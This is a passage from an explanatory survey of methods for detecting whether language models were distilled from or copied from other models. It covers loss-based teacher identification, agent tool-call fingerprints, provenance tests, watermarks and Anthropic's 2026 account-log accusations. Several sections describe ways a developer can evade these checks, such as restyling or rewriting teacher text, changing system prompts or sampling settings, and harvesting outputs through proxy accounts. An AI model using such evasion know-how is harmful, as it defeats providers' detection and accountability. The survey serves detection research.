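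Archived runs rarely match in all these respects. Wang and colleagues instead gave every agent the same fixed set of coding tasks. Each of their fingerprints combines six runs into 272 features, which include both the averages and the variation between runs. Running the models afresh also lets an investigator give them equal reasoning effort.

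## Identifying the teacher from a model's text and token probabilities

Comparing agents' working habits takes many runs in the same scaffold. Ordinary replies are easier to collect, and open models' token probabilities are also available. Researchers have used both kinds of data to try to identify a model's teacher.

### Similar replies and mistaken identities

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposed two tests that need only a model's replies. In the first, a judge model rates from 1 to 5 how closely the replies match GPT-4o's in style, logic and content. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Alibaba's Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63. Lee and colleagues interpret high scores as a sign of distillation.

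Results for known students cast doubt on whether the score measures distillation. With R1 as the standard, the six models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning scored only 3.24 to 3.78 on a set of mathematics problems. With OpenAI's o1-preview as the standard, R1 scored 4.68 on problems from the same collection, level with OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini. If the score measured distillation, R1 would have been distilled from o1-preview far more heavily than the six models were from R1. More likely, strong models tend to answer mathematics problems in similar ways.

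The second test tries to make a model misidentify itself. Software repeatedly rewrites 50 manipulative prompts while asking questions such as which company developed the model, and a judge counts replies that identify the model as another known model. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 produced the most such replies. DeepSeek-V3 misidentified itself in 25% of attempts, or 7% under a stricter count that excluded prompts containing identity-related words.

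A developer can train this behavior away. Lee and colleagues describe Microsoft's Phi-4 as a model designed for distillation from GPT, yet it usually named Microsoft as its developer, sometimes together with OpenAI. Qwen2.5-72B made false claims about its identity in 21% of attempts before instruction training and in none afterward. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rate fell from 29% to 8%. Base models may have higher rates because they have learned mostly from web text, which includes many conversations with ChatGPT, and have not yet been trained to give their own names. Lee and colleagues instead conclude that base models are more distilled than finished ones. The Llama base model had the highest rate in this comparison, although the finished version's replies were the least like GPT-4o's.

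Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's statement that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The Chinese company iFlytek gave a similar explanation when its Spark model appeared to name OpenAI as its developer. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves. It attributed the mistakes to hallucination because these models' outputs differed markedly from those of the models they named. This difference is good evidence that the models weren't simply renamed copies, but it doesn't rule out training on some of the named models' outputs.

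It has since become common for models to misidentify themselves occasionally. *who do llms self identify as*, a 2026 LessWrong post, reports how 190 models answered short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages. About 60% gave another model's name at least once, though the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. A Claude model called itself Qwen in Chinese and DeepSeek-V3 in Russian, and an OpenAI model said that Anthropic had trained it. One such answer doesn't prove distillation, since Claude gave the names of models from two companies that people accuse of copying Claude.

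A model that consistently gives the same wrong name is more suspicious. When three versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2 gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time. But *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, another LessWrong post, points out that some developers have specifically trained their models not to call themselves ChatGPT, which could leave Claude as the most likely wrong answer. The evidence is also unstable. In the post's tests on July 17, 2026, the newer Kimi K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 runs. Three days later, it did so in none of 40, apparently because Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

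### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compared suspected students with their own earlier checkpoints to separate the effect of recent training from that of old web text. They checked which candidate teacher's text had become more predictable to the student since the earlier checkpoint.

The method uses the loss, which is the negative of the average log-likelihood per token, so likelier text has a lower loss. For each candidate teacher's text,

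relative score = earlier checkpoint's loss − suspect's loss.

Suppose there are two candidates, A and B, and the losses are as follows:

| Text written by | Suspect's loss | Earlier checkpoint's loss | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The relative score is higher for A, which suggests that A is the teacher. The suspect has improved much more than the earlier checkpoint on A's text, where the average token is now about 1.5 times as likely as before (e^0.4), compared with 1.1 times for B's. The suspect's loss alone would suggest B, because it is lower on B's text, but that text was already easy for the earlier checkpoint to predict, perhaps because B writes in short, plain sentences.

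The investigator sends public prompts to every candidate teacher, keeps up to the first 2,048 tokens of each reply, and calculates the two losses on it. The candidate with the highest average score is the likely teacher. The candidates only have to supply text, so they can be closed models. The suspect and its earlier checkpoint usually have to be open because the method needs token probabilities from both, although Rawat and colleagues describe it as black-box.

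### Picking the teacher from a list

Rawat and colleagues first tested the method on students they had trained themselves. They fine-tuned four small open models on about 1,000 replies from one of three teachers, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B, to one of two sets of prompts. Of the 24 resulting students, they kept the 19 that had improved at mathematics. The candidate teachers were the three real ones and Gemma-3-27B, which had taught none of the students. For each student, the investigator's prompts came from the set not used in its training.

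The relative score identified the right teacher for all 19 students. The suspect's loss alone identified it for 2, which is worse than guessing, and overlap in short word sequences identified it for 9. Word overlap identified the teacher every time it was Llama but never when it was GPT-OSS-120B. Lee and colleagues' first test is based on similarity between replies, which can therefore fail completely even for a known student.

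A student's teacher can be identified after very little training. When Rawat and colleagues checked a student after every 16 examples, they could identify all three teachers after 32. The first 16 had no effect because the learning rate was still near zero, so a single update to the weights was enough. The method also worked when the students had trained on mathematics and the investigator's prompts asked for code. A test this sensitive might also detect a small amount of a teacher's text that entered the training data by accident, and ranking a teacher first doesn't measure how much the student learned from it.

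The choice of earlier checkpoint can matter more than the paper's phrase "reasonably robust" suggests. For students built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the method still worked with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the earlier model. With either of two Llama models without instruction training as the earlier model, it never identified GPT-OSS-120B when that was the teacher. Ordinary instruction training evidently changes the losses enough to hide the effect of distillation.

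Unusual instructions to the teacher can also hide it. Llama-3.3-70B normally answers mathematics problems under numbered "Step" headings, which appeared in all 200 replies the researchers checked. When they prompted it to use a different style and trained four students on the results, the method identified the teacher for only two. Showing each candidate a few of the student's replies before collecting the candidate's text raised this to three. A developer who wanted to avoid detection could presumably go further, for example by having another model rewrite the teacher's text. Rawat and colleagues did not test this and say it is unclear which of the two models their method would then identify.

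The next test used seven public models known to have been trained on R1's outputs, six by DeepSeek and one, s1.1-32B, by outside researchers. The ten candidate teachers included o1, o3 and three Claude models. R1 ranked first for all seven models on both sets of prompts. The earlier checkpoint in this test was the model each developer had started from, but an investigator seldom knows exactly which model that was.

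### Deciding whether any distillation occurred

A ranking always puts some candidate first, even if none of them is the teacher, so Rawat and colleagues also measured the margin, which is the top candidate's average score minus the second's. In the example above, it is 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3. A real teacher should score clearly higher than the other candidates, while candidates that had no part in the training should score about the same as each other.

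They report distillation only if the margin passes the following test:

1. Set a threshold using models whose teachers are known.
2. Calculate the difference between the winner and the runner-up on each prompt, and test whether the average is significantly above the threshold.
3. Multiply the p-value by the number of other candidates, because the best of many will lead by some margin through luck.
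4. Repeat with a second set of prompts. Both sets must pass and must name the same teacher.

The test compares the margin with a threshold, not with zero, because almost any margin is significantly above zero with enough prompts. If the differences on 200 prompts have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average has a standard error of 0.035. A margin of 0.08 is then more than two standard errors above zero, but barely above a threshold of 0.067. A margin of 0.3 is more than six standard errors above that threshold. Requiring the same result on two sets of prompts guards against choosing a candidate that leads on only one kind of question.

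To measure the threshold's accuracy, Rawat and colleagues tested each student on both sets of prompts, once with its real teacher on the list and once without. This gave 76 cases for their own students and 28 for the public models. In half of each group, the right answer was that no teacher on the list was responsible. A threshold of 0.067, chosen to fit the 76 cases, was right in 85.5% of them. On the public models, it was right in 53.6%, hardly better than guessing. Most of the errors were probably false alarms, since the smallest margin for any R1 student was 0.105 when R1 was on the list, well above the threshold.

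The results depended on which models had been used to set the threshold. The last two columns show the full significance test, with agreement between both sets of prompts:

| Models used to set the threshold | Models tested | Threshold correct | Real teacher detected | Wrong teacher named when the real one was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other students, same teachers | Own students | 63 of 76 | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
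| Students of other teachers | Own students | 46 of 76 | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Own students | Public models | 15 of 28 | not reported | not reported |
| Other students of R1 | Public models | 26 of 28 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

A threshold works well if the researchers set it with other students of the same teacher. With an unfamiliar teacher, the threshold was right in only 60.5% of cases, and the full test named a wrong teacher for 5 of 19 students. The margin depends much more on the teacher than on the student. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B, which write out their reasoning, produced large margins, and the test detected all 12 of their students. The test detected Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't reason before answering, for only 1 of its 7 students, even though that model ranked first for all 7.

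An investigator who suspects a particular source model could deal with this by training several small models on its outputs and using them to set the threshold. Training on those outputs may breach the provider's terms, and small models trained on one teacher may not represent a large model trained on many kinds of data.

Every model in these tests had been distilled from a teacher. The cases labeled as having no distillation were also distilled models, but with their real teacher removed from the list of candidates. The study therefore doesn't show how often the test would falsely detect distillation in a model that had improved between versions through reinforcement learning or its developer's own data.

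### When the teacher's reasoning is hidden

For closed source models, the most serious limit is missing reasoning text. When Rawat and colleagues removed R1's reasoning and kept only its final answers, the method no longer identified R1 for any of its students. They also used a finer measure, sorting each candidate's scores from highest to lowest and comparing the candidates rank by rank. R1 won 97.2% of these comparisons with its reasoning included, but only 0.5% without it. With ten candidates, chance would give 10%, so the method consistently pointed to the wrong teacher.

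Final answers are a small part of the text the students learned from. On one set of prompts, R1's full replies averaged 5,086 words, while its final answers averaged 284. Comparing a closed model's answers with another model's full reasoning therefore puts the closed model at a large disadvantage.

The experiment is harder than many real cases, however, because R1's students had trained on reasoning that the simulated investigator could not see. A developer who copies a closed model through its API usually sees no more than the investigator does. The results for Llama-3.3-70B may be a better guide because its students had trained on answers alone. The method ranked Llama first every time, but usually by too small a margin for the method to report distillation. If an imitator had learned its answers from a closed model and its reasoning from an open one, the open model would probably rank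 first.

### Unusual characters in o1's text

A second kind of trace comes from OpenAI's o1 and o3, which use unusually many characters outside ASCII, the basic set of 128 letters, digits and symbols. Rawat and colleagues wrote each o1 reply in two forms, one with the original characters and one with each unusual character replaced by a code, such as "\u2022" for a bullet point. They then calculated how much the replacement raised the loss, again relative to an earlier checkpoint. The increase should be larger for models that have learned this pattern from o1.

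Four small models that Rawat and colleagues trained on o1's answers and reasoning summaries had gaps of 0.057 to 0.073. Nine Llama and Gemma controls, which probably did not learn from o1, had gaps of −0.073 to 0.037. The two groups didn't overlap, but three of the nine controls had gaps significantly above zero, so significance alone can't identify a student. The test used only 100 prompts from one set, and they call it a cue rather than standalone evidence.

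Such characters can also have an innocent origin. Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks* reports that o3 and o4-mini insert a special narrow space into their text, which OpenAI attributed to a "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning." If that explanation is right, reinforcement learning might produce a similar pattern in another developer's models.

### QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied their methods to three cases in which nobody outside the companies knows the answer. They present the results as preliminary because a real model may have several teachers and the candidate teachers may have learned from one another.

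The evidence is strongest for Alibaba's QwQ-32B. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, between QwQ's preview in November 2024 and its final version in March, so R1 could have been the teacher. With the preview, a recent model from the same family, as the earlier checkpoint, R1 ranked first on both sets of prompts, well ahead of the next candidate. Alibaba could also have used reinforcement learning to make QwQ reason at greater length, which might have made R1's text more likely without any copying. GPT-OSS-120B is a partial check on this because it also writes out its reasoning but came out too late to be a teacher, and it ranked lower. More controls of this kind would strengthen the case.

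For DeepSeek-R1, the method ranked o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview near the top, even though o1's hidden reasoning should have lowered its rank. But the earlier checkpoint was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much older and smaller model than DeepSeek-V3-Base, which R1 was built on. The comparison therefore covers everything DeepSeek changed between DeepSeek-MoE-16B and R1, including web data that contained OpenAI's answers.

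R1's character gap was 0.937, about 13 times the largest gap among the models known to have learned from o1. But R1 was compared with a much older model, while the known students were compared with their immediate predecessors. A much newer model may handle unusual characters better for many reasons, so the size of R1's gap isn't overwhelming evidence that it learned from o1. The controls were at most about one generation newer than their earlier checkpoints, so they don't show how large a gap a longer interval would produce.

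DeepSeek told the referees of its journal article that R1 had not copied reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web data would have included AI-generated text, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that an earlier model, R1-Zero, generated R1's first reasoning examples, and that human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 helped to rewrite them in a more natural style. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be certain that R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples, but said that other laboratories' attempts to replicate it suggest that the method works without them. Those attempts can't show whether DeepSeek used them. Rawat and colleagues are not entirely independent either, since one of them works at OpenAI, which also supported the research with gifts.

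The third case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, mainly shows what happens without a suitable earlier checkpoint. Rawat and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, from 2019. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest as possible teachers of GPT-OSS-120B, while o1 ranked low, even though it is an obvious candidate, coming from the same company. The researchers suggest that o1's hidden reasoning lowered its score. The character gap fell from 0.83 to 0.32 when GPT-OSS-20B replaced GPT-2 XL as the comparison model. They consider any conclusion about GPT-OSS highly uncertain.

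### Scoring the student's replies under the teacher

A provider that knows its own model's token probabilities can reverse the test and calculate how likely that model, the suspected teacher, is to produce the suspect's replies. This requires only text from the suspect, so the suspect can be a closed model. Rawat and colleagues tried a simple version, which identified the right teacher for only 9 of their 19 students. Like the suspect's loss in the original test, this version did not correct for text that is easy for any model to predict.

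*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) adds such a correction for models that answer questions about images. Its method, DistillTrace, sends the same questions to the suspect and to four unrelated reference models. It converts the teacher's probability p for each token in a reply to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and averages them over the reply. For example, if the average is 2.1 for the suspect's reply and 1.6 for the reference models' replies, the difference is 0.5. A statistical test then checks whether the differences tend to be positive across 200 questions. Because the reference models serve as the baseline, the investigator doesn't need the earlier checkpoint.

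On 64 students of four known teachers, DistillTrace had an AUC of 0.85, meaning that a real student scored higher than an unrelated model 85% of the time. Seven existing fingerprinting methods scored between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than chance. But with a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models, DistillTrace detected only 33% of students. This fell to 12% when the suspect model ran with different system prompts and to 10% when its sampling settings changed. A developer can easily change either one. The method also needs questions similar to those used for the distillation.

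Two hundred queries cost only an estimated 57 cents, but for most frontier models only the provider has the necessary token probabilities, so an outsider could not repeat the calculation to check the provider's result.

A provider can also watermark its model's text in advance with a subtle statistical pattern that students pick up in training. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested this on 1,200 students of up to 8.2 billion parameters. At a significance level of 0.001, its method detected 45% of them, while an earlier method detected 1.3%. Watermarking can't help with text released before the provider began using it.

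## Fingerprints that detect copied or substituted weights

Fingerprinting methods test whose weights a model runs on, which can't be learned by finding the model's teacher from the likelihood of its text. A customer who pays for one model can use them to check that the service isn't running a cheaper one, and a developer can check whether a supposedly new model is a modified copy of the developer's own.

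A student built on other weights, such as the Llama models DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning, may carry no such fingerprint of its teacher. Huang and colleagues treat modified weights and distillation as separate threats. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) also treats distillation as a separate task, in which the teacher must be picked from a list of candidates using only the student's weights.

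A match is evidence that a service runs the source model or a version of it. If the source model is closed, that would mean either the service secretly forwards requests to it or its weights have leaked. A mismatch doesn't rule out that the service's model was distilled from the source model. It doesn't fully rule out copied weights either, because modifying a model can weaken its fingerprint.

### How an agent repairs a failed tool call

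Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, identify the model behind an agent from its mistakes. They ask the agent to copy an awkward string exactly into a tool call. Some models garble the string, and the tool returns an error because it accepts only correctly formatted input. The agent retries until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

The first error depends partly on the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. Model families usually have different tokenizers, which may split the same string at different points. The repairs depend more on the model itself. After the same error, the larger of two Llama models more often corrected the formatting, while the smaller one often cut the string short and failed again.

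For each candidate model, Zhao and colleagues estimate how likely each first result is, and how likely each repair is given the one before it. They then choose the candidate that makes the observed sequences most likely. Suppose that after a formatting error, model A corrects the formatting 60% of the time and model B does so 20% of the time. Observing one such correction triples the odds of A over B.

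The six candidates were GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models, two Qwen2.5 models and a Mistral model. The five open models were instructed to say they were GPT-4o. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

| Evidence used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Writing style | 29.6% |
| Probability of the text under each candidate | 52.6% |
| First result only | 66.8% |
| Repairs, ignoring their order | 77.0% |
| First result and repairs in order | 96.0% |

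These figures come from 50 test strings per identification. Accuracy was still 92.8% with ten strings, but 65.2% with one.

First errors alone gave almost exactly the accuracy expected from a method that always recognized the tokenizer and then guessed between the models that share it. Such a method would identify GPT-4o and Mistral every time and the other four models half the time, for an average of 66.7%. First errors alone were 50% accurate at telling the two Llama models apart, and the same for the two Qwen models. Adding the repairs raised accuracy to 93% for the Llama pair and 97% for the Qwen pair.

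The 96.0% may not carry over to other models. Zhao and colleagues ran 100 trials per model, but only 50 strings were available for testing, so every trial at the full budget used the same 50. The repeated trials mainly show that these six models behave consistently. The method also assumes that the real model is among its candidates.

The method relies on tokenizers, which limits what it can reveal about imitation. The more differently two models' tokenizers split a string, the more the models' failure rates tended to differ (a correlation of 0.54). When the researchers stopped selecting strings that the tokenizers split differently, accuracy fell to 84.5%.

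A student normally keeps the tokenizer of the model it was built on. If a developer trained a Qwen model on GPT-4o's traces until it chose the same tools in the same order, the model would still split text the way Qwen does, so AgentTrace should distinguish it from GPT-4o. That result would be correct about the weights but wouldn't rule out distillation. By contrast, the procedural fingerprints of coding agents were close for a student and its teacher.

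The repairs might follow a different pattern from the first errors, because a student trained on traces that include failed calls could learn how its teacher recovers from them. But Zhao and colleagues didn't test any students. Matching first errors also don't prove shared weights, since the two Llama models have different weights but the same tokenizer.

### Agreement with a suspected parent

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether one model derives from another by comparing single tokens:

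1. Send the same random prompts to the suspect, the candidate parent and a set of control models, and record the first token each one writes. Avoid prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to".
2. Calculate how often the candidate's token matches the suspect's, and do the same for each control.
3. For each control, test whether the candidate's rate is significantly higher.
4. Report a derived model only if the candidate beats every control after a correction for multiple tests. With three controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/3, the next at most 0.05/2 and the largest at most 0.05.

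Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 45% of 1,000 prompts and with three controls on 40%, 38% and 31%. The p-values are about 0.012, 0.0007 and far below 0.0001, so the candidate passes. With only 300 prompts, the five-point lead over the closest control would have a p-value of about 0.11, and the candidate would fail.

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. One set had 10 general-purpose base models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the other had 57 more varied base models with under 1 billion. The test had to find the parent without being given a suspect. Precision is the share of named parents that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent the test found:

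| Prompts | Larger models: precision | Recall | Smaller models: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Testing with more prompts identifies more parent models but also produces more false positives, because it detects small leads in similarity that have causes other than shared weights. With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall was 80–90%. Recall can't rise much further, because the true parent was the most similar model in only 93% of cases in one set and 89% in the other.

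The controls matter more than the number of prompts. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included models specialized in fields such as medicine and programming. Two medical models may agree often because they cover the same subject, and if all the controls are general-purpose models, that agreement looks like shared ancestry.

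### Traces of the training order

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) object that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own derivative. They propose a test in which shared data can't produce a false match.

One test for copied weights relies on models memorizing recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so the order is random. An unrelated model may have learned from the same documents, but there is no reason for it to assign higher likelihood to those that came later in this developer's order. The developer therefore calculates the suspect model's log-likelihood for a sample of training examples and correlates it with their position in the order.

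Random shuffling also makes the p-value exact. The developer could reshuffle the order 999 times and recalculate the correlation each time. If the model is unrelated, the chance that the real order gives a higher correlation than all the others is 1 in 1,000. In practice, a formula gives the same answer without reshuffling. A developer who flags only models with p-values below 0.001 will wrongly flag at most one unrelated model in 1,000 on average, whatever the training data contained.

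The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. A correlation of 0.02 would not be statistically significant with 1,000 examples (p of about 0.26), but with 100,000 its p-value would be below 10⁻⁹. Subtracting an unrelated model's log-likelihoods removes some of the variation in how predictable the texts are, and this cut the number of queries needed about tenfold.

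Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with published training orders. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Four of the exceptions were Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters, the smallest size tested, and the test detected nothing in at least two of those. The results also suggest that pythia-2.8b-deduped is probably mislabeled. Its documentation says it was trained on deduplicated data, but it showed no correlation with the order of that data (p = 0.91) and a very clear one with the order of the original data (p of about 10⁻⁶⁰).

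Few outsiders can run the test, because developers rarely publish their training data, let alone its order. A company with a closed model could run the test internally to check whether an open model contains its weights, but others would have to trust the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

A low p-value shows only that the suspect is not independent of the developer's training run. A student is not independent of it either, since it learned from text that the developer's model wrote. Such text carries a trace of the training order. In another experiment, the researchers compared how likely a text was under the model that wrote it and under copies whose final training data had come in a different order. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 640 tokens of text gave a median p-value of 0.0014. The study didn't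 include any students, so it is unknown whether enough of this trace survives in a student to affect the main test.

### Five methods on one benchmark

Each of these studies used its own models, so their accuracy figures aren't comparable. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests five methods on the same 56 public models. The models form seven groups, each with a base model, its instruction-tuned version and six variants. Comparing each of the 14 base and instruction-tuned models with the other 55 models gives 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones.

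Stemma compares models by their wrong answers, because shared wrong answers are more informative than shared right ones. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, it selects 40 that the source model gets wrong in a distinctive way. The source model must keep choosing the same wrong option when the options are reordered, clearly prefer it to the others, and choose it more consistently than an unrelated model does. Stemma then asks the suspect model each question with the options in four different orders. The score is the share of the 160 answers that match the source model's choice.

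The other methods were Model Provenance Testing and three earlier fingerprints. LLMmap compares replies to eight fixed queries, LLMPrint uses specially optimized prompts to reveal preferences between pairs of words, and ZeroPrint measures how replies change when words in the prompt change. In the table, detection is the share of related pairs a method finds when it wrongly flags no more than 1% of unrelated ones:

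| Method | AUC, usual formats | Detection | AUC, plain prompts | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stemma | 0.967 | 87.8% | 0.965 | 89.8% |
| Model Provenance Testing | 0.556 | 19.4% | 0.988 | 81.6% |
| ZeroPrint | 0.617 | 19.4% | 0.807 | 13.3% |
| LLMmap | 0.665 | 10.2% | 0.652 | 4.1% |
| LLMPrint | 0.516 | 7.1% | 0.625 | 8.2% |

Model Provenance Testing did badly in the usual formats mainly because the models received different input. Chat models normally get each prompt inside a template, whose extra text can change the first token of the reply, while base models get the prompt alone. When every model got plain prompts, Model Provenance Testing had the highest AUC. An outsider testing a commercial service usually can't remove the template, so Stemma's results are more relevant there. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test the full Model Provenance Testing method, because they scored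 agreement alone, without comparing it with control models. They also ran a reduced version of LLMPrint to save computing time.

The benchmark includes "distilled" variants in six of the seven groups, but they don't show that a fingerprint can identify a teacher model. Each variant started from its group's own weights and then learned from a different model. One, judging by its name, is a Mistral model trained on the outputs of a Qwen-based version of R1. The benchmark labels it as related to Mistral and unrelated to Qwen, so a method that also detected the teacher's influence could lose points.

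Three of the groups are built on different Qwen models, which have similar designs and training but separate weights. These groups test whether a method wrongly identifies similar models as copies. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version made the same choice on 39 of Stemma's 40 selected questions. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B agreed on 10, the number expected from random guessing among four options. On 40 randomly chosen questions, the first pair agreed on 32 and the second on 21, a much smaller difference.

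Even a 1% false-positive rate is high for a search through many models. If 10 of 1,000 models derive from the source, Stemma would find about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others. Zhang and colleagues warn against basing an accusation on a score alone and recommend considering it alongside licensing and development records and other technical evidence.

Fingerprints that use a model's internals can still match unrelated models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six such fingerprints on 56 models from the same seven families, counting any similarity of 0.5 or more as a match. Three methods that compare the models' internal activity correctly identified only 0%, 2.1% and 28.6% of unrelated pairs as unrelated.

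Unrelated models score as similar partly because of a statistical error in the usual similarity measure. With 200 inputs and 8,192 values per input, that measure gave 0.976 for two sets of random numbers, while a corrected version gave 0.001. But seven unrelated trained models still had an average similarity of 0.69 after the correction, compared with 0.46 when their weights were random. Training evidently leads unrelated models to represent text in similar ways.

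A higher threshold would help some of these methods, but not all. Even after the correction, one of them scored the base version of Qwen3-1.7B as more similar to an unrelated Qwen model (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

The two methods that compare weights directly flagged no unrelated pairs but missed 6% to 8% of related ones. Tang and colleagues' own method, which measures how much each layer changes the model's internal state, made no errors at this threshold. All six methods need access to the internals of both models, so only the closed model's provider could use them to compare it with an open one.

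### Fingerprints that pass to students

A provider that wants to detect students as well as copies can train a distinctive pattern into its model's answers before release. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, PROSE, which fine-tunes a model so that its answers on one subject, such as mathematics word problems, end with a sentence that has one of four secret structures. The wording and numbers vary, but the relationship between the parts of the sentence stays the same. To test a suspect, the provider asks it 100 ordinary questions on that subject and counts how many answers end this way.

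The threshold for a match allows for sentences that happen to have the right structure. None of the 100 answers from each of three models without the fingerprint did. With 95% confidence, the true rate for each of those models is therefore at most 2.95%. To keep the chance of wrongly flagging a model below 1 in 1,000, the number of matching answers must reach

100 × 0.0295 + √(100/2 × ln 1000) = 2.95 + 18.58 = 21.5,

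which rounds up to 22.

For the distillation test, Sun and colleagues trained students on 1,000 replies from a fingerprinted version of Qwen2.5-3B and varied how many were about mathematics. When none were, the students didn't pass the threshold. When 50 were (5%), the fingerprint appeared in 57 of the 100 answers, and with larger shares the number leveled off at around 90. Five other embedded fingerprints failed at every share. Most of them consist of secret questions with fixed answers, and an imitator's ordinary questions are unlikely to trigger those answers.

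The fingerprint carries over to student models because it is a regular pattern in ordinary replies. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) found the same for models that control robots. A mark hidden in random noise left no detectable trace in students (AUCs of 0.504 and 0.508), while a repeating pattern in the robot's actions was detectable (AUCs of 0.74 to 0.87) but less well hidden. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) uses another approach, in which the student learns to prefer a secret set of tokens.

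PROSE also passed all 57 tests on fingerprinted models (three models under 19 conditions each) and raised no false alarms on three unfingerprinted models. But Sun and colleagues used those same unfingerprinted models to set the threshold. A model that naturally ends its answers in one of the four ways could exceed a rate of 2.95%, and the guarantee would not hold for it. The distillation test used only one small teacher. The provider also has to choose the subject in advance.

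A positive result wouldn't show whether the suspect's developer collected the replies itself or got them from text others had published. It also wouldn't distinguish a student from a modified copy, since both inherit the fingerprint. A provider could check for copied weights separately with its training order or a method like Stemma. If the suspect matched only on PROSE, training on the model's text would be the more likely explanation.

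## Account records and what a provenance claim needs

A provider that suspects distillation can also check its own logs, which record who sent each request, from where, how they paid and what the model replied. These logs can show that someone was collecting outputs even if the resulting student behaves nothing like its teacher. Where the public accusations of 2026 give any evidence, it is mostly of this kind.

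### Anthropic's first accusation

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that three Chinese companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies got access through proxy services that resell it.

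To reach that conclusion, Anthropic had to tell distillation from ordinary use. It looked for heavy traffic on a few subjects and for near-identical prompts that arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests.

Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure to work out who was behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity. The metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic fitted its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This switch is weaker evidence than the metadata because ordinary customers also try new models.

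Outsiders can't check Anthropic's published conclusions because it didn't release the logs. SCSP, a US think tank that shares Anthropic's concern, describes the counts in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* as provider-reported allegations that nobody has independently verified. It also cautions that a proxy service's presence doesn't prove that all its customers are distilling. Anthropic reports that one such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so the number of accounts is a poor measure of the amount of distillation.

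The statement mentions "behavioral fingerprinting" systems, but these look for patterns in API traffic. They don't compare Claude with the suspects' models.

OpenAI made a similar accusation that month. It told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs, as Just Security reports.

### Seven labs in September

The counts soon grew. In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. On September 10, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese labs and gave totals for five of them. Dividing each total by the number of days gives the averages in the last column:

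| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

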